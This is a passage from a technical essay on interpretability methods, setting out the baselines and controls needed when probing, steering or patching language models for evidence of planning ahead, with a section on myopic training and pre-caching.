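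Shuffling the words of a prompt raises a different difficulty. The network learned from ordinary text, and a scrambled line is unfamiliar to it. If the probe's score drops, the order of the words may have mattered for the rhyme, or the network may simply process scrambled text badly. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, separated the two effects. They trained small language models on Wikipedia articles in which 512 tokens of altered text came before the text to be predicted, with a new model for each kind of alteration, so that no model met its alteration for the first time in the test. They then measured how much of the benefit of those 512 tokens the alteration removed:

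$$\frac{\text{loss with altered context} - \text{loss with intact context}}{\text{loss without the context} - \text{loss with intact context}}$$

Shuffling all the words removed 41% of the usable information for predicting the first 256 tokens after the altered text, and 84% for the next 256. Deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% for the first 256. Since more than half of the information for the nearer tokens remains after shuffling, it would not be surprising if a probe still did fairly well on shuffled prompts.

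O'Connor and Andreas also altered the context only at test time, for a model trained on intact text. Most alterations hurt its predictions considerably, including some deletions that had removed no usable information when the model was trained on them. Feeding scrambled prompts to a finished language model is the same kind of test. Retraining a large model on scrambled text is seldom practical, but retraining a text-only predictor takes little compute. If the predictor is trained on shuffled prompts from the start, its score shows how well the words alone predict what comes later.

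Swapping contexts keeps the text closer to normal. In the carrot couplet, a researcher could keep "grab it" and replace the words before it, giving "She dropped a biscuit and ran to grab it". If the probe still predicts "rabbit", the rhyme sound and a loose theme of food were probably enough for that prediction. The model may now end its second line differently, so the researcher should let it write the line and score the probe against both the old ending and the new one.

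The replacement should be on the same topic as the original because topic alone carries a good deal of information. O'Connor and Andreas replaced the context with the preceding 512 tokens of the same article, which usually had a similar subject. This related text kept 45% of the usable information for the nearer tokens and 31% for the farther ones. If the new first line were about a court case, the probe might stop predicting "rabbit" only because the line no longer concerned food or animals, and the researcher could mistake the loss of the topic for the loss of a plan.

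Removing the context makes the input even more unfamiliar to the model, because it takes away the topic along with the details and leaves only a fragment. O'Connor and Andreas addressed this by training their comparison model with some of its context blanked out.

### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a probe at the line break correctly predicts the model's rhyme word for 62% of 200 test couplets. Guessing the most common rhyme gives 18%, a probe trained on shuffled labels gives 17%, and the same probe trained on the embedding of the first line's last word gives 60%. The probe at the line break beats that last baseline by only two points, or four couplets, which could easily be chance. A paper that reported only the first two baselines could claim a lead of 44 or 45 points.

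The two-point gap might still understate what the network adds. Suppose both probes are right on 100 couplets, only the hidden-state probe on 24, and only the embedding probe on 20. A probe given both inputs could then reach 72%, 12 points more than the embedding alone, if it relied on whichever input gave the right answer for each couplet. If the combined probe stays near 60%, the hidden state at the line break adds almost nothing that a linear probe can use. The model may still have chosen its rhyme by then, but this result would not be evidence that it had.

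### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, one of the best-known early tests, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict up to four tokens ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a language model from 2021. They used linear probes and a second method, in which they trained a short artificial prompt, copied the hidden state into its last position and let GPT-J continue the text. This second method correctly predicted the token two places ahead more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts from counts of adjacent tokens.

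The lead looks large partly because the bigram model is a weak baseline for this method. When GPT-J had to produce the "York" of "New York" from a hidden state, it also received "New", the token in between. GPT-J can predict a lot about what follows "New" without the hidden state. A closer baseline would use the same learned prompt and intermediate token, but with a hidden state from an unrelated passage. The linear probes received only the hidden state and did much worse. At layer 14, where the learned prompt did best, their results for short and long tokens average roughly 25%, about five points above the bigram model.

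Pal and colleagues also took their test cases from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The learned prompt was right 26% of the time where the model was least confident and 95% where it was most confident, and a predictor with access only to the text would probably also be more accurate on the passages where the model was confident. However, accuracy for the token two places ahead peaked in the middle layers, so the hidden state probably held more than a copy of the latest token. It could have included other words from the context, or something computed from them. The method also did about as well on ordinary text as on multi-token names, so such names don't explain the result. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that other baselines are possible, such as recurrent networks, and they gave the bigram figure only for the token two places ahead.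 As Hanna and Ameisen note, Pal and colleagues didn't call their finding planning.

### Tools that turn hidden states into text

Later tools decode longer stretches of future text. *ParaScopes* (2025), which decodes the next paragraph or section from a model's hidden states, defines a "residual stream decoder" as any method that reconstructs future content from those states "better than chance". That standard is too low for paragraphs. A decoder that picked up only the subject of an article would easily beat chance, because an article that has covered a country's history and geography will quite likely turn to its economy or its people. The paper also says that such decoders should outperform baselines without access to the model's "planning" representations, which is a better standard. For a paragraph, the most informative baseline of this kind would predict what comes next from all the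 text so far, with as much training and computing power as the decoder.

The same reasoning applies to natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes another's hidden states in words. The describing model is in effect a very powerful probe, and it may infer the rhyme itself rather than read it from the hidden states. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the family of predictors is so large that usable information comes close to mutual information, all of which is already in the prompt. A useful control would have the same describing model predict the ending from the visible text alone. Another would give it hidden states from an early layer, where the network has done little computation. The autoencoder's descriptions would need to include the actual ending more often than either control does, particularly in couplets where several endings are plausible.

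### Whole responses, and a reply

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, made a broader claim. They probed hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, for six properties of the coming response:

- its length;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- which animal a story would feature;
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning;
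- whether its answer would be correct;
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

The probes predicted all six to some degree, and Dong and colleagues took any non-trivial prediction as evidence of planning.

Dong and colleagues mainly compared their probes for the last four properties with random guessing. This is a weak baseline because they used greedy decoding, so the prompt completely determined every label. An ordinary reader could also predict many of the labels from the prompts. A request for a detailed essay leads to a longer response than a request for a definition, and a complicated maths problem usually takes more steps than a simple one. A probe on a separate text encoder would show how much of the result comes from such clues. It should get the same tuning as the main probes, for which they searched over eleven sizes and across the model's layers.

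They do offer evidence against a trivial explanation. Probes trained on one set of prompts still worked on another, for example when moved from one collection of maths problems to a harder one. This rules out quirks of a single dataset, but the probes could still be detecting how long or difficult a problem looks, which would carry over between collections. They also argue that the information builds up through the layers instead of being present in the initial embeddings, which suggests learned computation. But when prompts end in the same words, their initial embeddings at the last position are identical, so no probe could tell them apart there. Probes on later layers would do better even if those layers only collected words from the rest of the prompt. Testing an untrained copy of the network would help to show how much of the improvement comes from learned computation.

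Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy starts high, falls in the middle of a response and rises again towards the end. They interpret this as a broad plan, followed by local word choice and then a clearer plan. As they partly acknowledge, accuracy could rise at the end simply because the outcome is easier to guess from a longer text. The dip may instead occur because they trained the probes on hidden states from the prompt and then applied them in the middle of the response, where the same information could be stored in a different form.

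Hanna and Ameisen repeated this experiment in their test with animal stories, using only the four most common animals. For Llama-3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5. The original finding therefore held up for Llama, at least as to what a probe can predict.

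The patch rarely produced the other prompt's animal, even though it replaced the hidden state at every layer of the prompt's last position and so included whatever the probe had been reading. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The patch had more effect on Llama-3 8B than on the other models, and Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan spread over several features would be harder to change. The original story sentence was also still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it when naming an animal. A probe at the end of the prompt can predict the animal from the same sentence, whether or not the model has already chosen one.

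## Testing whether the representation is used: what an intervention must control for

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a middle layer of a language model. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe would read the subject's gender from the neuron without error, but the network never uses it, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input. Real networks often contain directions that have no role in the task at hand, although they don't contain neurons as disconnected as this one.

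*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. The last condition suggests a test for use, in which a researcher makes the state wrong on purpose and checks whether the output goes wrong in the matching way. If a model's state represents that one dog is left, and a researcher changes that state to represent three, the model should write "are" instead of "is".

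### Removing information and putting it in

Ablation removes information from a hidden state, usually by setting a feature to zero, and tests whether the output depends on it. Steering and patching insert information and test whether it is enough to change the output. Either kind of result can mislead on its own. If removing the "rabbit" feature changes nothing, the model may still have been using it, because another mechanism can produce the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistics, calls this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms could each produce the behaviour alone. If adding the feature makes the model write "rabbit", the model can respond to the feature but may not do so in normal operation.

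A transcoder describes an MLP's output as a sum of feature directions $w_i$, each multiplied by an activation $z_i$ that measures how strongly the feature is present. Changing one activation from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ adds

$$\Delta = (z_i' - z_i)\,w_i$$

to the MLP's output, and the model carries on from there. Setting the feature to zero adds $-z_i w_i$. Multiplying it by five adds $4z_i w_i$, a push four times as large in the opposite direction.

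### The choice between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen made these two changes in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion trained weights (0.6B to 14B). They used prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an" because the answer is "accountant". Their test set describes 458 professions and objects, of which 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". Each prompt begins with one solved example, such as a description of a biologist, to show the model the format. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. On the "an" cases, the two smallest models always failed, the 4B model did better, the 8B model did better still, and only the 14B model got more than 80% right.

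Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning features at the last word of the prompt, "is". They counted an active feature as a planning feature if it raised the score of the planned noun, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero on prompts that a model had got right, and multiplied them by five on prompts that it had got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying raised it considerably. Both effects occurred almost only on prompts that call for "an".

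Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to "a" being far more common in English, so that a model needs information about the noun only to produce "an". That is plausible, but it makes the zeroing result harder to interpret. Almost any damage to the hidden state might make a model revert to its default, so it would lose "an" and keep "a" even if no plan was involved. The multiplying result is stronger evidence, because there is no particular reason for damage alone to make the rarer article more likely.

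### Any large push disturbs the output

A hidden state far outside its usual range can change the output for reasons unrelated to planning. Choosing prompts by outcome adds a second problem, because a disturbance can mostly only lower accuracy where the model is right with high probability and raise it where the model is wrong. An intervention that only made the model's output probabilities more even could therefore produce both of the expected results.

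An experiment can control for this by disturbing the model just as much in an irrelevant way. For a prompt with $n$ planning features, Hanna and Ameisen randomly picked $n$ other features active on the same word and changed them in the same way. Zeroing the random features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them never produced the improvement seen with the planning features. The multiplying result is therefore again stronger evidence than the zeroing result.

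Their control matches the number of features but not the size of the push. Since multiplying by five adds $4z_i w_i$, a feature that is twice as active moves the state twice as far, and features for the noun that the prompt describes may well be among the most active. A stricter control would take a random feature direction $r$ and rescale it:

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = \lVert \Delta \rVert \,\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

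A feature is a better choice for $r$ than a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything the model uses, so it is too weak a control. Sokoban studies use random probes as a similar control. A feature for another noun is better still. Boosting "accountant" in a prompt about teachers should turn "a" into "an", while an equally strong boost to "teacher" in a prompt about accountants should not make "an" more likely.

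Researchers also need to count incoherent outputs separately. A model pushed hard towards the word "day" may write it four times in a row, and a score that only checks whether the word appears would count this as a success. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards particular words in children's stories, they had Claude judge whether each text was coherent up to the target word. They judged 100 outputs by hand and agreed with Claude on 80% of them. Most of the disagreements were over incoherence that Claude had missed. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and had wording that prepared for it.

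### The push may change the input instead of the plan

Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at "grab it", the end of the first line, with one from a line that ends in "fright". If the second line now ends in "night", the patch may only have changed the model's representation of the first line. A model that improvises could also produce "night", since it attends to the first line when the rhyme is due.

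An intervention should come after the input has ended, and the researcher should check that the model still reads the input correctly, for example by having it repeat the first line of a couplet. Researchers disagree about whether a couplet's line break comes late enough, because the representation there may only hold a copy of the word before it.

Hanna and Ameisen intervened at the word "is", which comes after the whole description. The timing is right, but the task makes it hard to separate the plan from the input, because the description means the same thing as the planned noun. They observe that the planning features seem to represent the word in general, not just when the model is planning. Boosting "accountant" might therefore only strengthen the model's interpretation of "handles financial records". The model could still meet their definition of backward planning, but the plan would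 be modest, since understanding the description and choosing the goal would be the same step.

Hanna and Ameisen's other successful English task separates the two better. A prompt such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" calls for "is", because the next number is 1. The model has to calculate that number, which appears in the prompt only when one animal leaves a group of two. After boosting the feature for "1", a researcher could have the model say how many dogs there were at first and how many left. If it still gives five and four, the intervention changed the answer without changing how the model read the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen report no such check.

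### The feature may raise the next word directly

The direction for "accountant" could happen to point partly the same way as the row for "an" in the model's output matrix. Leaving aside the final rescaling, a push $\Delta$ would then change the gap between the two articles by

$$\Delta \cdot (u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}})$$

where $u_{\text{an}}$ and $u_{\text{a}}$ are their rows, even if no later layer reacted to the push. Together with a general tendency to write some article after "is", this could be enough to tip the choice.

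To measure this direct contribution, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing the model's other features at their original values, so that they could not respond to the change. Zeroing did much less harm than before, and multiplying made the correct article less likely about as often as it made it more likely. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later features. The models do contain features that could carry this effect, because they specifically make "a" or "an" more likely.

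The same test gave a more mixed result in Chinese, where a counted noun needs a suitable measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the planned noun and boosted those from another sentence, for example replacing horses with birds. The measure word changed to match in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they froze everything downstream, about half the effect remained. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun makes both more likely. The noun would then still cause the measure word, but the model would not need a separate step to choose a measure word that fits the noun.

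In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen took features from the "a" or "an" task and boosted them in children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features evidently don't make the articles more likely by themselves, which supports the frozen test. But the result also limits the finding, because outside the definition format, the noun's representation usually led the models to write the noun without preparing for it.

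### Choosing the layer and strength on the test data

A researcher who tries 40 layers at five strengths tests 200 interventions. If none has a real effect, about ten will still pass a test at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result with an untrained copy of BERT. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in the model's hidden states correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove this result too.

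The researcher should choose the intervention's layer and strength on one set of prompts and report the result on another. They should also run the same search for the random baseline. Otherwise they could be comparing, for example, the best of 200 targeted interventions with a single random one.

Hanna and Ameisen had little room for tuning in the article experiment, because they used the same multiplier for every model and prompt and selected features by a rule that didn't depend on the effect on the article. They found the strengths for their couplets by manual search, so testing on separate couplets matters more there. In the story experiment, they averaged their main figures over three strengths, which also avoids reporting only the best one.

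### Counting samples that are not independent

Twenty continuations of each of five couplets make 100 outputs but only five couplets. If a model has a ready rhyme for one of them, all twenty continuations may succeed for the same reason. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that such a sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

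Here $n$ is the total number of outputs, $m$ is the number per prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 100 outputs give about as much information as ten independent ones.

Templates cause the same problem, but it is harder to see. Hanna and Ameisen's subtraction task has 360 prompts, the number you get by combining ten animals with the 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9 that leave a positive difference. Only eight of those pairs leave exactly one animal, so the 80 prompts that call for "is" rest on eight subtractions. If the model treats dogs and cats alike, a perfect score on these prompts is closer to eight independent successes than to eighty. In the Chinese task, 52.2% corresponds to 47 of the 90 possible swaps among ten sentences, and these swaps aren't independent because each sentence takes part in many of them.

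The article task is better in this respect because each prompt describes a different thing. However, the multiplying test used only the prompts a model had failed. The 14B model got more than 80% of the 105 "an" prompts right, so its result is based on at most about twenty prompts.

A researcher can handle repeated samples by averaging the outcomes for each prompt before comparing conditions. Error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, or whole subtractions for a template, rather than individual outputs.

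### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

These controls don't settle whether the model simply stores "an accountant" as one unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer this objection with the "is" and "are" task, where the results were broadly similar to those for articles. Zeroing or multiplying the planning features changed the verb only where "is" was correct, and intervening on random features had little effect. Freezing everything downstream removed most of the effect, though somewhat less of it than for articles. However, we can learn little from the comparison with "are", because the models never failed on "are" and had fewer planning features for the larger numbers.

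The smaller models' mistakes are more informative. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog", while the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to fit the verb. So the smaller models could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect the verb, as one would expect from improvisation. That makes them a useful baseline for the larger models, since the task and the arithmetic are the same and only the agreement is missing.

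The researchers ran the same test with articles. When given the wrong article ("a" for "an", or the reverse), the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30% to 40% of cases. If "an accountant" were stored as a single unit, the noun should rarely follow the wrong article. Together with the stories in which the noun appeared without its article, this is fairly good evidence that the models represent the noun separately. However, the ability is inconsistent. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few planning features to change.

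### When a search can find any algorithm

The transcoders in these experiments learned their features without reference to planning. Other methods search directly for the variable a researcher has in mind, and a flexible enough search can appear to find that variable even if the network doesn't represent it.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. A researcher might propose the algorithm "choose a rhyme word $R$, then write a line that ends on $R$". She then looks for the part of the hidden state that corresponds to $R$. Copying that part from one run into another should change the output just as changing $R$ would change the output of the algorithm. One common method learns a reversible map $\phi$ that re-expresses the hidden state as a new list of numbers. It swaps some of these numbers between two runs and then maps the result back:

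$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The method trains $\phi$ to maximize that share, so a high score partly reflects how well the training worked.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed an early way for this to go wrong. An intervention on part of a hidden state can succeed by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that the hidden states of two inputs differ by 2 along a direction $d$, which has no effect on the output, and don't differ at all along a perpendicular direction $s$, which does affect it. Patching along $d$ does nothing because the output ignores it, and patching along $s$ does nothing because there is no difference to copy. But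 patching along the direction halfway between them, $v = (d+s)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the state by

$$(2d \cdot v)\,v = \sqrt{2}\,v = d + s$$

which includes a step of 1 along $s$. The output changes, and $v$ looks like the model's own variable. In a reply that *Parasite Features* summarises, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that a genuine representation can also have a component that later layers ignore, so relying on one doesn't by itself discredit a result.

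*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a much more general result. If $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always give different hidden states and that, at each layer, every possible output can be reached from some hidden state. As with unlimited probes, the hidden state identifies the input, so a powerful enough map can work out the algorithm's variable from it. The map can then pick a hidden state that leads to the required output.

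Their experiments also included networks that can't do the task. In one task, models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed variable was the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, untrained language models of every size they tried scored 100%. An untrained three-layer network scored over 80% on a simpler task with yes-or-no answers. For the largest language model, a flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training and followed the model's ability much more closely. Even they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too.

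Anyone who claims to have found a planning variable in this way should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map and giving the map the same amount of training. Only the margin by which the trained network outperforms that copy counts as evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison as a formal test but describes it as a low bar, and suggests others, such as comparisons with partly trained versions of the network.

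Geiger and colleagues reply that the theorem is less damaging than it looks. They accept that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense if any map is allowed. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the map, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. One of Sutter and Minder's own experiments supports them, because the flexible map scored poorly when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. The equivalent test for couplets is to fit the map on some rhyme sounds and test it on others.

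Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't solve the problem. *Parasite Features* shows this with a rule that English doesn't have, in which verbs are singular after "man" and plural after "woman". Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, for a variable that makes verbs follow this rule. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found one with a strong effect, by joining a direction that distinguishes the subjects' gender to an unrelated direction that controls verb number. An untrained copy of the model would probably not expose this, because the verb-number direction exists only in a model that has learned agreement. Searching for a deliberately absurd variable is a better control. If the absurd variable scores as well as the planning variable, the search is too permissive.

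Ablation can also help. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map found a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and swapping it changed the answers as predicted. Removing the two dimensions that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The variable could control the sum, but the model could add almost as well without it. Since another route might have taken over, Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat this as strong evidence, not proof.

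They also checked where the model's hidden states lay without intervention. For real subject-verb agreement, states from singular sentences lay in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and states from plural sentences lay in the region where it writes plural verbs. For the absurd rule, the states for men and women were clearly separated, but both lay in the singular-verb region, and only the intervention moved any of them out. A planning variable at a line break could fail in the same way if the map combined a copy of the first line's sound with a direction that controls the last word. To rule this out, a researcher can check whether, without intervention, the hidden states from couplets that the model ends on "rabbit" already lie in the region where the intervention produces "rabbit".

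## Testing whether it was learned for the future: the myopically trained model

Even if replacing the hidden state at the line break of the carrot couplet changes the rhyme, and the effect survives every control, the model may have learned to compute the information there for another reason, such as predicting the next word. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained one network normally and a second in the same way, except that errors at later positions could not influence what it learned to compute at earlier ones. If the second network predicts text just as well, the ordinary network had little need to prepare for later positions.

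### How later errors reach earlier positions

In training, a language model predicts each next token in existing text. The loss $\ell_i$ at position $i$ is the negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training software adds up the losses and computes the gradient, a list of how much the total would change if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

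A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. To see where the gradient comes from, Wu and colleagues pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. Information only moves to the right, so the loss at position $j$ depends on the copies at positions 1 to $j$ and on no others. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

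The terms in the first sum adjust the computation at a position to improve the prediction at that position. The terms in the second sum adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction, but only through attention. If the model gives "rabbit" too low a probability at the end of the couplet, one of these terms changes what the network computes at the line break. Next-token training can therefore produce pre-caching, even though each loss concerns only one next token.

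A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms in the first sum and 2,016 in the second. The first sum can still be larger, and it consistently was when Wu and colleagues measured both in saved training checkpoints of Pythia-410M. Later work has used the same split for other purposes, such as estimating how much each token of a response is worth in further training (*AlphaToken*, 2026).

### Myopic training and two measures of its cost

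Wu and colleagues removed the second sum with a stop-gradient. Each position still attends to earlier hidden states, but the gradient computation treats those states as constants. Training therefore never adjusts an earlier position to make it more useful to a later one, so any information there that helps later positions is breadcrumbs.

Formally, the weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

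where the positions before $i$ run on $\tilde\theta$ and only position $i$ runs on $\theta$. In words, no other weights would improve the present predictions, given the hidden states that $\tilde\theta$ has already produced. The myopia gap is then

$$\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training arrives at myopic weights if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and depends more on the present computation than on past ones. The loss of a real network is not bowl-shaped, so the proof covers only an idealised case.

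The definition also counts some weights as myopic that myopic training would be unlikely to find. If a network solves a task perfectly by storing information for later, no change to its present computation could improve its score, so its weights count as myopic and the gap for that task is zero. But nothing in the gradient of myopic training favours storing that information. Experiments measure the difference between two training runs, which can therefore be much larger than the gap as defined.

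The other measure, the local myopia bonus, starts from one ordinarily trained network with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat c(\theta^*) = \max_\theta \sum_i \big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big]$$

This bonus is how much the network's present predictions could improve if it stopped preparing for later positions but could still use the ordinary network's hidden states. To estimate it, Wu and colleagues froze the ordinary network and trained a new one that took all its earlier hidden states from the frozen one. A large bonus would mean that the ordinary network makes less accurate predictions at the present position in order to improve later ones.

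### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The network repeats the current number when the switch is off and adds up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. It never needs the sine of the current number for the current answer, but it may need it for any of the next ten.

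A two-layer network can do this in two ways. It can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in the first layer as each number arrives, so that attention in the second layer only has to collect the ten sines. Alternatively, it can collect the ten raw numbers in the second layer and compute the whole sum there, which is far harder for a layer of the same size. Only the first method involves pre-caching. The table gives the loss divided by $p$, because only that fraction of positions needs the sum. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26 on this scale.

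| $p$ | Chance that no later answer needs a given sine | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero, and at $p=1$ they did no better. Their hidden states suggest a crude version of the second method. The ordinary networks learned to store the sines even at $p=0.01$, where most of the sines are never used in a later answer.

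This task also shows a weakness of the local bonus. At $p=0.3$ the ordinary network's loss is only 0.0030, so changing its present computation could reduce the loss by at most that much. Its bonus must therefore be almost zero, even though it depends on pre-caching for nearly all its success. The bonus measures how much preparation worsens the present prediction, which can be very little when the network has spare capacity.

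### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 on 4.6 million passages from a reading-comprehension collection, each cut to 64 tokens. The average loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. The locally myopic network, which read the hidden states of the frozen ordinary one, reached 3.26. A network with no access to earlier positions did much worse, at 5.33.

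The gap is therefore 0.12 and the local bonus 0.02. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does with earlier text. The myopic network got 94% of the benefit that the ordinary one got from seeing earlier tokens (1.93 out of 2.05). It did slightly better than the ordinary network at the start of a text, where there is little earlier text to use, and fell behind as the text went on. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, which matters for a difference as small as 0.02.

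A difference of 0.12 in loss means that the ordinary network gives the correct token a probability about 13% higher on (geometric) average than the myopically trained one does. For comparison, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, built a transformer with two hidden states for each token, one mostly for predicting the next token and one for later positions to read. In a network of about GPT-2's size, this lowered the loss by 0.048, and an ordinary network didn't catch up even with twice as much training text. The data and training differed, but by this standard a difference of 0.12 is considerable.

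Monea and colleagues argue that predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete when they share a hidden state. Their design separates the two tasks, and its advantage over ordinary transformers grew from 0.042 at 53 million weights to 0.068 at 1.68 billion. However, the design also gives the network an extra step of computation for each token. Against a control with the same extra step but no separation, the advantage was between 0.019 and 0.021 at every size. So the growth seems to come from the extra computation, while the benefit of separation stays small and roughly constant. That benefit is close to GPT-2's local bonus of 0.02. This may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that the two tasks conflict only mildly in ordinary text.

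### Larger models

Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, using 10 million sequences from a large, mixed collection of text. The gap grew with model size from 70 million weights upward. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest models.

This result is hard to interpret, partly because the sequences were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer distances. Both versions also started from checkpoints that had already had ordinary training, because training such large models from scratch would have taken far more data. The myopic version therefore inherited whatever pre-caching the checkpoint had learned. Myopic training doesn't reward those features, but it removes them only if something else needs the capacity, so the measured gap may be too small. The gap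 could also be too large, because a bigger model may have more to reorganise when the training rule changes and may not have finished within 640 million tokens. A researcher could check this by training both versions for longer and seeing whether the gap levels off.

The 2023 online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports a similar trend in models from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. Myopic training worsened performance only minimally in the smallest model, and the effect increased with scale. The essay describes training separate sets of ordinary and myopic models, with settings tuned for each, which would avoid the problem of inherited features. But it gives no numerical results and calls the experiments preliminary, so it adds only a little support.

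### The same network on other data

The myopia gap depends on both the architecture and the dataset. Wu and colleagues showed this by training the same GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers. When multiplying a four-digit number and an eight-digit number, the ordinary network got 99% of answers exactly right and the myopic one got 26%.

They also padded the numbers with extra zeros. Predicting a padding zero is trivial, so the network can use those positions to work on the product. When they padded numbers of up to five digits to ten digits instead of five, the ordinary network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic network's fell from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network had apparently learned to calculate during the padding. Myopic training doesn't reward this, and the longer input probably made it harder for the myopic network's attention to find the relevant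 digits.

Large models can now make some use of such filler too. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition maths problems without written reasoning. Adding meaningless text before the answer, such as a count up from one, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. This looks like pre-caching, since working on the problem doesn't help to predict the next number in a count. But without a myopic version of Opus for comparison, the result shows only that the extra positions help.

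Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny four-layer networks on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than GPT-2's. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of network. Of the features tested, only a token's position in the story owed much to pre-caching.

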